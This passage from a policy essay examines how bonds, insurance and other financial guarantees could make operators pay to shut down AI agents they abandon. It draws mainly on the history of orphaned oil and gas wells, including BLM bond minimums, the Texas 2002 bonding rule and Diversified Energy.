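The problem is smaller when the people at risk are the company's customers. Shavell points out that customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the company a reason to make it safer. Financial requirements may then do more harm than good. The restaurants are customers, so they could insist on expiring tokens or choose a better-funded supplier. But they would need to know how close the company was to failing, and a wholesaler left with a disputed order isn't the company's customer.

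Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose treating a company that can't pay and one that nobody can find as separate problems. An orphaned agent can involve both. A guarantee provides money when the operator has none, but a victim can claim it only after tracing the agent to that operator.

### When it pays to walk away

A firm saves money by abandoning an end-of-life duty if

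C > F + V + S

where C is the cost of doing the work, F is what the firm itself loses when a regulator claims the guarantee, V is the value of the business it gives up, and S is the expected sanction, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

Suppose the ordering company would have to spend $50,000 to shut its agent down properly. If it walks away instead, it loses the $15,000 it deposited with a regulator and its remaining business, worth $20,000. It also faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, which adds an expected $5,000. Walking away therefore costs $40,000, which is $10,000 less than shutting the agent down. If the deposit were $30,000, walking away would cost $55,000, and the company would do better to finish the job.

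A failing company has less reason to protect its business or avoid sanctions, because a business with no customers is worth little and a fine doesn't deter a company that can't pay it. By the end, the guarantee may be the only thing the company still stands to lose, so it has to match the full cost of the work to give the company enough reason to do it. Even then, a company with no cash may be unable to do the work, and somebody else will have to use the guarantee to pay for it.

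Even a company that intends to do the work can gain by postponing it. If the ordering company has a 20% chance of failing this year, delaying the $50,000 job until next year reduces the expected cost to its owners to $40,000, before counting any interest they earn. *Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup* (Insley, 2024) describes research finding that oil and gas firms in Alberta use "temporary" closure to avoid clean-up costs, and that most of the wells are very unlikely to reopen. An AI operator could similarly pause its old agents for years without cancelling their credentials.

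Owners can also leave costs behind without a bankruptcy. Boyd describes firms that sell their assets piece by piece and dissolve before their environmental liabilities come to light. Owners of an AI company could similarly pay themselves the remaining cash and close the company while its agents were still running.

### What the public has to pay

If the firm doesn't do the work, the remaining bill is

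shortfall = max(0, C − B − R)

where C is again the cost of the work, B is the amount the guarantee actually pays, and R is what the bankruptcy estate contributes. The "max" simply means that the shortfall can't be negative, so a guarantee of $60,000 for a $50,000 job leaves nothing for the public to pay.

R is often close to zero. Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), said that bankrupt companies often have little money left when environmental costs come up. The *Redwater* rule puts clean-up first, but it can't increase the amount left.

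B and F can differ too. A firm that posts a cash deposit loses exactly what the regulator receives. But if a surety pays the regulator $50,000 under a bond and the failed firm has nothing left for the surety to recover, the firm loses almost nothing. The bond then protects the public but does little to stop the firm from walking away.

Boyd argues that when the cost of a job, C, is predictable, the guarantee should equal C, because a larger one ties up money for no benefit and a smaller one leaves part of the bill unpaid. The firm can deposit somewhat less than C at the start if the money will grow to C by the time anyone needs it. If the cost is uncertain, Boyd recommends covering the highest realistic figure. The firm can do this by buying insurance instead of setting aside the whole sum.

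C should also be the cost of hiring an outsider. The engineer who built the ordering agent might switch it off in an afternoon, but a contractor would first need to find the accounts, prove that the liquidator had authorised the work and read any documentation.

Firms have an obvious reason to underestimate their closure costs. Boyd cites a U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 100 facilities that had estimated the cost of closing their landfills. Eighty-nine of them had underestimated it, by a total of about $450 million. A regulator that accepts an AI operator's estimates without checking them should expect similar underestimates.

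### Who stands behind each guarantee

Regulators can ask for several kinds of guarantee, which differ in who loses money when the firm defaults and who has a reason to monitor it beforehand.

| Instrument | Who bears the loss | Who monitors the firm | What happens if the guarantor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The firm, up to the deposit | The regulator, which checks that the deposit is large enough | A bank failure could put some of it at risk; safe government securities largely avoid this |
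| Segregated trust fund | The firm, up to what it has paid in | The trustee and the regulator, which check the payments | A new trustee can take over if the old one kept the money separate |
| Surety bond | The surety, unless it recovers the money from the firm | The surety | The firm must find a new bond, or the cover may be worthless |
| Letter of credit | The bank, unless it recovers the money from the firm | The bank | The firm must find another bank |
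| Insurance | The insurer, for the losses the policy covers | The insurer, if it can observe the risk | Claims may go unpaid |
| Self-bonding | The public, once the firm is insolvent | The regulator | The firm is the guarantor, so both fail together |
| Pooled fund | The other firms that pay the levy | The fund's managers or the regulator | The levy rises, or the public pays |
| Trailing liability | Earlier owners | Earlier owners, when choosing a buyer | The bill passes to another earlier owner, or to the public |

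A cash deposit gives the firm the clearest incentive to clean up. Davis (2012), in *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers*, explains that a firm that leaves a clean site gets its deposit back with interest, whereas it doesn't get an insurance premium back. Davis also notes that a bankrupt driller's ordinary creditors can't take the bond. But a small company may need the money to run its business.

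A segregated trust fund spreads the expense over time, but if the firm fails in year three of a ten-year payment plan, most of the money may not have been paid in. The fund also protects the money only if the trustee follows the rules. Boyd reports that auditors heard of banks releasing trust money to waste companies without the regulator's approval.

A surety bond lets the firm pay a yearly fee instead of depositing the full amount. Insley puts the usual fee for oil and gas firms at 3% to 5% of the bond. The firm remains liable throughout, so the surety, unlike an insurer, doesn't expect to bear the loss. Schubert (2002) told Congress that a surety checks whether the firm is likely to do the work and whether it could repay the surety if it didn't. A surety that doubts the firm can demand collateral. *Surface Mining* (1988), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the U.S. Congress, found that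 some sureties wanted collateral equal to the bond's full value, which makes a bond hardly easier to afford than a deposit.

A letter of credit works much like a surety bond, with a bank in place of the surety. It usually lasts a year and renews automatically. Boyd advises letting the regulator draw the money if the bank ends the arrangement and the firm hasn't found a replacement. Otherwise the bank could cancel as soon as it saw the firm getting into trouble.

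Insurers, unlike sureties, normally pay claims for solvent clients as well as insolvent ones, so their prices depend more on how risky the client's activities are. Coverage also depends on the policy's wording. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so it could be useless to a restaurant that discovers bad orders after the operator has stopped paying premiums. An "occurrence" policy covers events during the policy period even if the claim comes later. Neither necessarily covers an agent that first causes harm after the policy has ended.

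Self-bonding provides no outside money. *Reclamation Performance Bonds*, a guide from the U.S. office that oversees coal mining, describes self-bonds as "legally binding corporate promises without separate surety or collateral" and limits them to firms that pass financial tests. The regulator has to keep checking the firm's accounts, and Boyd says environmental regulators are not especially good at this. A guarantee from a strong parent company can be better, but the same crisis may bankrupt both firms. A "captive" insurer, which belongs to the company it insures, has the same problem.

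A pooled fund can pay for sites or agents that nobody listed, because the money isn't tied to one operator. Alberta, for example, charges all its well operators a levy that helps clean up after bankrupt ones. But if careful and careless firms pay the same levy, no firm saves money by taking more care. Boyd makes this criticism of state funds for leaking fuel tanks. Those funds also made it harder for private insurers to compete.

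Trailing liability gives a seller a reason to care whether the buyer can afford the clean-up. Shavell makes the general case for extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the firm causing the risk. But trailing liability sets no money aside, and it can't help if every earlier owner is insolvent or if the failed company was the first owner.

Guarantors fail fairly often over the course of a long duty. Boyd cites EPA figures for 1984 to 1990 in which about 1% of insurers and banks failed each year, and about 1% of approved sureties lost their federal approval. At 1% a year, a guarantor has almost a 10% chance of failing within ten years.

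A guarantor can also fail when the firm it covers is failing. In 2000, the U.S. Treasury withdrew its approval from Frontier, an insurer that provided about half of the waste company Safety-Kleen's financial assurance. Safety-Kleen filed for bankruptcy the same year and couldn't replace Frontier's bonds. It had missed three deadlines to do so by the time Boyd wrote about it. The EPA could have closed the company's sites, but that would have cut off the income it needed to meet its obligations.

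### An example with 200 agents

The figures in this example are invented, except for the range for the surety fee, which comes from the oil and gas industry. Suppose a company registers 200 agents. An outside contractor would charge $3,000 to find, stop and document each one, perhaps 20 hours of work at $150 an hour. The contractor would also need $400,000 for fixed costs, such as recovering the main accounts, storing logs and answering customers. The estimated total is $1 million, so the company buys a surety bond for that amount.

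The company then fails with nothing left for its creditors. The contractor finds 100 agents that aren't on the list, and the fixed costs run $200,000 over budget.

| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listed agents | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Unlisted agents | $0 | $300,000 |
| Fixed costs | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Total cost, C | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Paid by the surety, B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
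| Paid by the estate, R | $0 | $0 |
| Shortfall | $0 | $500,000 |

The company met its bonding requirement in full, but the public still has to pay $500,000 or leave some of the work undone. If the company had been allowed to self-bond, the shortfall would have been the whole $1.5 million.

The bond also costs money while the company is healthy. At 4%, the middle of Insley's range, the company pays $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years. The surety keeps these fees, so they can't be used for the shutdown. AI companies might pay a different rate, since sureties have much less experience of how often AI agents need an outsider to shut them down.

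A $1.5 million bond would have covered the full cost for another $20,000 a year. Over five years, the company would pay an extra $100,000 to protect against a $500,000 shortfall. If the chance of it failing with an overrun this large in that time is less than 20%, the extra fees exceed the expected benefit. A pooled fund might cover overruns more cheaply, since most operators wouldn't have an overrun.

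Charging by the agent also gives companies a reason to leave agents off the register. Each omitted agent reduces the bond by $3,000 and the annual fee by $120. The saving is small, but the company also avoids the work of keeping the register up to date. A regulator could compare the register with the company's cloud accounts, as the allied cyber agencies recommend doing for security, and charge more when the two don't match.

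### The case for asking for less

Insley argues that requiring a guarantee for the full clean-up cost can lose the government more in taxes and royalties than it saves on clean-up. In a model of a gas well in Alberta, a strict guarantee may make the owner drill less or close the well at a different time. In one version of the model, where clean-up costs rise only with inflation, both the firm and the government do better with no guarantee. If the costs rise steeply late in the lease, a guarantee increases the total value of the well.

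Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, likewise argue that a government that wants to maximise its revenue may reasonably require a bond for less than the full reclamation cost. These arguments are weaker for AI agents, because the government doesn't own a scarce resource that the ordering company pays to use, and if the company fails, the costs may fall on restaurants that received none of the tax it paid.

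A more relevant objection is that a large requirement could keep out small companies whose agents do more good than harm. Shavell finds that, for this reason, the best minimum asset requirement is always less than the full harm. A company with a promising product may be able to borrow against its expected profits to pay for a bond or insurance, but a founder with twelve employees and one year of accounts might find that difficult. A regulator could start by requiring a smaller bond for agents with few permissions and credentials that expire quickly, since these agents should cost less to shut down.

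### Why a shutdown bond won't compensate victims

Suppose, again for illustration, that the company with 200 agents also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 million disaster, perhaps by corrupting payment records at thousands of businesses. Its $1 million bond would cover only half a cent of each dollar of harm, even if the regulator could give all of it to the victims. The money would instead go to stopping the agents, so the victims would probably get nothing.

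Almost no company of this size could increase its bond to $200 million. But the expected harm is only $200,000 a year, so an insurer might cover the risk for that amount plus expenses and a profit. If it insured 1,000 similar companies, it would expect to pay about one such claim a year. This arrangement assumes that the disasters are independent. If a fault in one popular model caused ten disasters in the same week, the insurer might fail too.

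A judgment-proof company is unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's first example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for damage that the person with $30,000 could not have paid for. Governments can require it, but whether that makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can observe.

If the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can reward care with a lower premium. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 could reduce the chance of a $1 million accident by 0.1 percentage points. Without insurance, doing so saves them an expected $100, but with $500,000 of cover, it cuts their premium by $500. If the insurer can't observe care, the insured person may become less careful, since the premium no longer depends on their behaviour and paying it leaves them with less to lose. An insurer could probably check whether an AI agent's credentials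 expire, but would find it harder to tell whether employees read the logs or just click "approve".

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is fairly optimistic that insurers can reduce catastrophic risks from AI, particularly to people who aren't the AI company's customers. Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for the leading model developers, with a specialised insurer and a ban on insurers owned by a single developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research. The proposal also targets a few large developers, but the operators most likely to abandon their agents may be small.

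Even good liability insurance might not pay to shut down 300 idle agents, because they haven't yet injured anyone. An operator that could both leave agents running and injure people would need a bond or fund for the shutdown as well as insurance for the victims.

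## What happened with orphaned oil and gas wells?

US regulators have made oil and gas companies post bonds since at least the 1950s, but on federal land those bonds came to cover only about 5% of the cost of plugging a well. States have documented about 120,000 wells whose last operator is insolvent or unknown, and the public usually pays to plug them.

Stricter bonding rules can reduce abandonment. After Texas began requiring a bond from every operator in 2002, companies that left the industry abandoned far fewer wells, although the rule also drove out many of the smallest producers. It is much harder to get a bond from a company that already owns thousands of worn-out wells, because demanding one may bankrupt the company and leave the state with all the wells.

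### How a well loses its owner

A well's output falls as the pressure underground drops. When the well is no longer worth running, its operator has to plug it, which means removing old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths. An unplugged well can leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and contaminate soil and drinking water.

Regulators call a well "abandoned" if nobody has used it recently, even if its operator is solvent. They call it "orphaned" only if the operator is insolvent or can't be found.

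By the time a well needs plugging, the company that drilled it has often sold it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. According to NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year between 1992 and 2023, or about one sale every 13 years for an average well. Wells with low expected revenue changed hands more often and tended to go to companies smaller than the seller.

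These sales can make sense because a small firm with low overheads may profit from a well that a large company would close. But a small firm may also be judgment-proof, in which case an old well is worth more to it because it doesn't expect to pay for plugging.

The new owner can delay plugging a well by keeping it producing a small amount. Most states classify a well as idle only after twelve consecutive months without production, according to *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026), so a few barrels a year may be enough to restart the count. *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that analysts and environmental advocates have heard of companies in Texas doing this to avoid a plugging bill of tens of thousands of dollars. The practice is hard to prove because a well that barely produces may just be old.

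Starting in 2027, Texas will let wells stay inactive for no more than 15 years, according to *Texas bill sets 15-year limit for inactive oil and gas wells* by PBPA, an association of Texas oil producers. Some of its members wanted a 10-year limit, but others buy inactive wells and hope to restart them. A well that still produces a little isn't inactive, so the limit may not affect it.

Eventually the last owner fails. Remnant, a small company, took over old oil fields in New Mexico in 2015, briefly raised their output, and filed for bankruptcy protection within four years. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that its executives had moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed, and that 401 wells remained, more of them idle than pumping.

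An operator can also disappear without a bankruptcy. Armitage said on a podcast from Resources for the Future, a research institute, that some operators stop sending reports to the state, which then doesn't know who is responsible or where they are. There may never have been a record of who drilled the oldest wells, since nobody kept a register of drillers in Pennsylvania in the 1860s.

### How many wells there are and what they cost

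States have documented only some orphaned wells, and researchers believe there are several hundred thousand more. Orphaned wells are part of a larger population of abandoned, unplugged wells, many of which still have an owner.

Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, examined about 2,150 well sites in six states and found an average clean-up cost of about $67,000. Multiplying that by the number of wells gives a rough idea of the total bill:

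| Wells | Number | Cost at $67,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documented orphans | About 120,000 | $8 billion |
| Suspected orphans, not fully documented | 300,000 to 800,000 | $20 billion to $54 billion |
| All abandoned, unplugged wells | About 2.1 million | $141 billion |

Nearly a million other wells are still producing and will eventually need plugging. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) uses a figure of $271 billion for decommissioning every existing well in the country. Solvent companies will plug many of their own wells, so this figure isn't a forecast of what taxpayers will pay.

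Costs varied widely among the sites that Raimi and Cilento studied. Five cost $1,000 each, and nine cost more than $1 million. A regulator that sets a bond at the average cost would therefore be far short of the money needed for some wells.

In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion for plugging orphaned wells, which is less than the estimated cost of plugging the documented ones alone. States plugged more than 8,700 wells in 2023, up from 2,800 the year before. At the 2023 rate, they would need about 14 years to plug the orphaned wells documented today, even if no company abandoned another well. The federal money also gave states a reason to look for orphaned wells, so some of the recent increase in documented wells reflects better counting.

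Some wells are not worth plugging immediately. Plugging the sites in Raimi and Cilento's study cost about $145 million in total, while the benefits they could measure were only $30 million to $40 million, mostly from higher property values. They warn that the data are poor, but among sites with methane measurements, plugging cost more than the climate benefit in at least three-quarters of cases. A few wells leak heavily, and plugging those first would easily justify the expense. Identifying them requires measuring leaks, but in 2025 the federal programme substantially reduced its requirements for collecting such data.

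### Bonds that stayed the same for sixty years

The federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) leases public land to oil companies and must obtain an adequate bond from them before they drill. Until 2024, the minimum bond was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its federal wells in a state, and $150,000 for all its federal wells in the country. The first minimum dated from 1960 and the other two from 1951.

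None of the amounts rose with inflation. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, calculates that $25,000 in 1951 was worth about $310,000 in 2025 dollars. The average depth of wells also increased, from about 3,700 feet in 1950 to more than 6,000 feet in 2008, and deeper wells cost more to plug.

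A blanket bond covers many wells for a single sum. A $25,000 statewide bond provides $2,500 per well for a company with ten wells, but only $250 per well for a company with a hundred. Because adding a well requires no extra security, blanket bonds are the best bargain for companies that collect many old wells, the companies a regulator should worry about most.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well. It estimated that cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000, so the average bond would have covered about 1% to 11% of the cost. 82% of BLM's bonds were at the minimum, although it could demand more and had to if the operator had previously failed to clean up a well.

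A regulator's discretion to require a larger bond is therefore a weak safeguard. An official who raises one company's bond has to justify the decision and perhaps defend it on appeal, while accepting the minimum requires no explanation. If a government ever requires bonds from operators of AI agents, the default amount will probably matter more than regulators' power to raise it.

### The 2024 increase and the attempt to reverse it

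In April 2024, BLM raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state. It also abolished nationwide bonds and required the minimums to be adjusted for inflation every ten years. In June 2026, under a new administration, it proposed restoring the old minimums.

| Bond | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Minimum proposed in 2026 | Median clean-up cost of the wells covered | Average clean-up cost of the wells covered |
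|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 | $71,000 | $994,000 |
| One state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $497,000 | $4,686,000 |
| Whole country | $150,000 | Abolished | Undecided | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Taxpayers for Common Sense calculated the clean-up costs in the table, assuming $71,000 per well. At that rate, the 2024 minimum for a statewide bond is just enough for the median bond, which covers about seven wells. The average bond covers many more because some companies have hundreds or thousands of wells, and the new minimum would pay only 11% of its clean-up bill. BLM had raised the minimum twentyfold but still let a single bond cover all of a company's wells in a state.

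The $71,000 figure was too low. BLM based it on the average cost of 22 wells that it had recently paid to plug in three states, but the news organisations ProPublica and Capital & Main found that an employee had miscalculated the average. The mistake left taxpayers exposed to roughly $400 million more in costs. The reporters told BLM in December 2023, before the rule was final, but a spokesperson said that the issues weren't "significant enough" to correct.

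The sample was odd in other ways. Three of the 22 wells had supposedly cost only $500 each to plug, and BLM left out an Alaskan well that cost more than $13 million. Elsewhere in its research, BLM expected to spend $112,500 to $180,000 on each orphaned well.

Still, $71,000 may be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary well on land, since Raimi and Cilento later arrived at $67,000 from a sample about a hundred times larger. The more serious problem is probably that a single blanket bond can cover all of an operator's wells in a state. The $400 million error comes to about $4,400 for each of the nearly 90,000 wells on federal land, while an average statewide bond at the new minimum leaves more than $4 million in cleanup costs uncovered.

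BLM responded to such gaps by saying that it reviews bonds every five years and can then demand more. But ProPublica found that over the previous five years, companies had ignored more than 40% of those demands, and the 2024 rule didn't change how BLM enforces them.

The 2026 proposal would depend on those reviews even more heavily. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), cites a presidential order to remove obstacles to energy production. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, explains that BLM would return to the lower minimums and use the reviews to raise bonds case by case. BLM also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. Comments closed on 24 August, and by October there was no sign of a final rule.

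Some companies had not yet had to post the higher bond amount, because the 2024 rule gave holders of existing statewide bonds until June 2026 to increase them. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved that deadline to June 2027.

Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the lower bond minimums would expose the public to $6.2 billion in clean-up costs. That is the cost of cleaning up all 91,935 producing federal wells, minus the bonds BLM would hold, so taxpayers would owe this much only if every operator defaulted. The likely cost is much lower, though nobody can say how much lower without knowing which companies will fail.

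Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that Utah now bases a company's bond on its production and the number of its wells at risk of becoming orphans. Companies with many barely producing wells must post larger bonds, and Utah has limited their use of blanket bonds, which cover many wells at once. These rules match bonds to risk more closely, but they also give companies another reason to slightly overstate their production.

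### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on whether bonds change behaviour comes from Boomhower's study of Texas. An earlier Texas rule had required only some operators to have a bond or similar guarantee. In June 2001 the state passed a law that extended this requirement to every operator, and it began enforcing the law in March 2002.

Texas introduced the rule in a way that resembled an experiment. Oil companies there renew their operating licences every year in a month the state assigns, and each had to comply at its first renewal after the rule took effect. A company that renewed in March therefore needed a bond almost a year before one that renewed in February. Because companies couldn't choose their month, Boomhower could compare those that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't yet need them.

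Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, gives the share of companies that left the industry each year, from the smallest fifth of companies to the largest. The years run from March to February, so the 2002 column covers the introduction of the rule:

| Company size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
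| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest companies left in one year, while the largest were hardly affected. When a company in the smaller 80% became subject to the requirement, its output fell by about 5%.

Companies that left after the rule was fully in force orphaned about 3 wells a month in total, down from about 16 before. The number of orphaned wells per lease, with more weight given to companies with more leases, fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smaller companies.

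Violations of water-protection rules also fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The blowout result is less certain because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals.

A change in oil prices or technology might have produced the same pattern. To check, Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules. Louisiana had no similar jump in exits. In this comparison, the estimated effects on exits and orphaned wells stayed about the same, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%.

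The rule gave companies something to lose and also made them deal with sureties and insurers. According to the American Economic Association, premiums depended on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so a company with a bad record may have been unable to get coverage.

### Do bonds drive out small producers?

Oil producers object that large bonds tie up money that small companies need and can push them into default sooner. *Federal Oil and Gas Well Bonding* (2026), an opinion article on the climate change blog Watts Up With That?, argues that this has already happened in states that raised their bond requirements, and that higher bonds can therefore lead to more abandoned wells.

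The objection has some merit because bonds have become harder to buy. An insurance broker told ProPublica in 2024 that sureties had once asked some oil companies for no collateral but now wanted 50% to 100% of the bond's value. Small operators told BLM that the surety market had not made the 2024 increase easier to manage.

Bonds did drive out small producers in Texas, though many of them were tiny. Companies in the smallest fifth each produced less than 1,100 barrels of oil or its gas equivalent a year, and earned less than $27,000 from it in 2010 dollars. Some high-cost production ended altogether, but Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

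The evidence is less clear on whether bonds hasten defaults. The 65% fall in orphaned wells comes from comparing companies that left after February 2003 with those that left earlier, including those that quit during the rule's first year without buying a bond. The result therefore shows that companies subject to the rule orphaned fewer wells, but not how many wells the rule caused other companies to abandon when they left.

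New owners apparently took over many of those wells. During the first year, the smallest 60% of companies transferred 15.6% of their leases, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Sales of the better leases rose most, so some of the worst wells may have had no buyer. But any surge in abandonment would have been temporary. Companies exited at a lower rate in 2003 than before the law, and those that left continued to orphan fewer wells for years.

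Texas also didn't require companies to guarantee the full cost of plugging. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* explains that the size of the bond depends on how many wells a company has, and reports that one bankrupt company, Weatherly, had a bond too small to cover the cost. The Texas results are encouraging because even a partial guarantee greatly reduced abandonment, but they don't show how many companies would survive having to guarantee the full cost. Orphaned wells are still a growing expense for the state.

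Armitage distinguishes two reasons a surety might charge the small companies more. If they are more likely to default, the higher price works as intended. If the surety can't tell the careful companies from the careless ones, the requirement will also exclude some good operators. Armitage considers it an open question how much of the extra cost comes from each. For AI agents, the second reason would probably matter more at first.

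### What happens to a well after it is sold

Requiring a bond at the start of a well's life can come too late for existing wells, so it matters what happens when those wells are sold. Armitage and her co-authors found that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that hadn't been sold. Sales to small companies had the worst results. Wells that went from a large company to a small one were about 9 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that stayed with a large company.

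The difference could arise because companies sell their worst wells. Armitage and her co-authors therefore accounted for each well's age, depth, past production, location and other things that affect how much it earns or costs to plug. They also looked separately at wells sold soon after a large merger, since those sales may have had less to do with the wells themselves. The difference remained. Armitage acknowledges that this doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale, so it is weaker evidence than the Texas experiment.

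Wells sold to small companies were more likely to keep producing, which gives some support to the industry's view that small companies are better at running old wells. But total production from sold wells was about the same as from unsold ones, so the sales delayed plugging without yielding much extra oil or gas.

Several states are considering requiring a larger bond whenever a well changes hands. A sale is a good time to require one because the seller is often still solvent and wants the deal to go through. If the buyer can't afford the bond, the seller has to lower its price, pay for the bond itself or keep the well. The requirement would stop sales made mainly to escape the plugging bill, but a buyer with lower running costs could still make a profit. It might also stop some useful sales if good small companies can't get a bond at a fair price.

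### Diversified Energy and the reluctant regulator

Diversified Energy has bought more old wells than anyone else. When Macey and colleagues collected their data, it owned about 68,000 wells in the United States, more than the next five producers combined. It produced an average of 711 barrels of oil equivalent per well, compared with 103,645 per well for the country's 25 largest producers. About 23,000 of Diversified's wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023.

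Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging all of Diversified's wells would cost between $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion. The company's 2023 revenue was $1.05 billion, and its market value was $1.14 billion. The estimate uses average plugging costs in each state, so the total would be lower if Diversified can do the work for less. Even half the estimated cost would exceed the company's market value.

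Macey and colleagues call companies like Diversified "too liable to regulate". If a state orders such a company to plug all its idle wells at once, the company may go bankrupt, and the state would then have to plug them. Even under a rule like *Redwater*, the company's assets couldn't cover a bill that large. If the state does nothing, the company stays in business and plugs at least a few wells each year.

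In 2021 Pennsylvania's environmental regulator signed an agreement under which Diversified would plug 50 abandoned wells a year. Macey and colleagues calculate that at that rate the company would need about 740 years to plug the wells it already has in the state. They suggest that the regulator may not have required more because it knew the company might not be able to pay.

Fear of a bankruptcy explains why a regulator wouldn't demand everything at once, but not why it would settle for so little. At Macey and colleagues' cost estimates, plugging 50 wells a year would cost around $3 million, or about 0.3% of Diversified's 2023 revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and other states could make similar demands, but Pennsylvania could surely have asked for more without bankrupting the company.

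The regulator's position also tends to get worse with time, because the wells earn less each year while the cost of plugging them stays the same or rises. A regulator that waits is betting that higher gas prices or a better-funded owner will rescue the company before its wells run dry.

Large companies benefit from this too. Chevron and the gas producer EQT have sold Diversified many ageing wells, and roughly a quarter of its wells came from major producers. Macey and colleagues argue that neither side of such a sale expects to pay for the clean-up, because the buyer can't afford it and the seller is no longer formally responsible. Landowners have sued, alleging that EQT sold wells that it knew Diversified couldn't afford to plug. A court can sometimes undo a sale intended to cheat creditors, but the Bankruptcy Code generally covers only sales made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing,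 and an old well may easily last longer than that.

Macey and colleagues conclude that the only reliable solution is to require companies to post bonds in advance for the full cost of clean-up. A regulator could then enforce the rules without worrying that taxpayers would have to pay. This wouldn't help the regulators already dealing with Diversified, because the company presumably couldn't afford a $3.3 billion bond any more than it could afford to plug the wells. For companies in that position, Macey and colleagues suggest an industry-wide levy or, as a last resort, public money in exchange for an orderly, supervised closure.

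### Making earlier owners pay

Offshore, the United States has a different rule. The government can make former owners pay to plug wells and remove platforms, which is a form of trailing liability. This applies to areas of seabed that the Interior Department leases under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, typically between 3 and 200 nautical miles from the coast. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Enforcing Legacy Environmental Liabilities for Offshore Oil and Gas Infrastructure* (2024) examines how the government can enforce this liability.

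Decommissioning a well costs much more offshore than on land. Raimi and Cilento cite estimates of $675,000 for a well in the shallow waters of the Gulf and an average of $25 million for one in deep water. One deepwater well could therefore cost as much as 370 ordinary wells on land. Few small companies could pay that, but the first owners of deepwater wells are often among the world's largest oil companies.

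A seller that might have to pay $25 million in ten years' time can require the buyer to set money aside as a condition of the sale. It also knows the well and the industry, so it may judge the buyer better than a government official would.

An earlier owner is usually liable only for what existed while it held the lease. Suppose company A drills ten wells and sells them to company B, which drills two more and then sells everything to company C. If C goes bankrupt, the government can order A or B to plug the first ten wells, but only B to plug the last two. If B has failed as well, no company has to pay for those two, even if A has the money. If A has also failed, the government has nobody to pursue for any of the twelve and must rely on whatever bonds it holds.

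That is most likely to happen to old, shallow wells that have passed through a series of small companies. It could also happen to several companies at once, because a fall in the oil price reduces the value of all their wells. If regulators have accepted smaller bonds from the current owner because a rich company backs it, they may find out too late that the rich company no longer exists.

Trailing liability also doesn't ensure that anyone does the work on time. *Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas* (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, 2025) cites a 2024 GAO report that more than 2,500 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning. Plugging the wells alone would cost about $1.7 billion, even if all of them were in shallow water. Most overdue wells still have an owner, and former owners have no reason to step in until the government orders them to.

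On land, former owners can sometimes be liable too. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Legacy Liabilities for Oil and Gas Wells under the Mineral Leasing Act* (2025) describes rules that let BLM pursue past owners of wells on federal land, as well as important gaps in those rules. The rules also depend on good records. A well that has changed hands every 13 years since the 1920s could have had seven or eight owners, most of which probably no longer exist.

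## What did mine reclamation bonding show?

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring their land before they start mining. Bonds meant to cover the full cost have been enough in about 70% of the defaults where regulators have worked out the final bill. The system has done much worse where states let companies guarantee their own cleanup costs, set bonds far below the cost, or relied so heavily on one insurer that they were afraid to make it pay.

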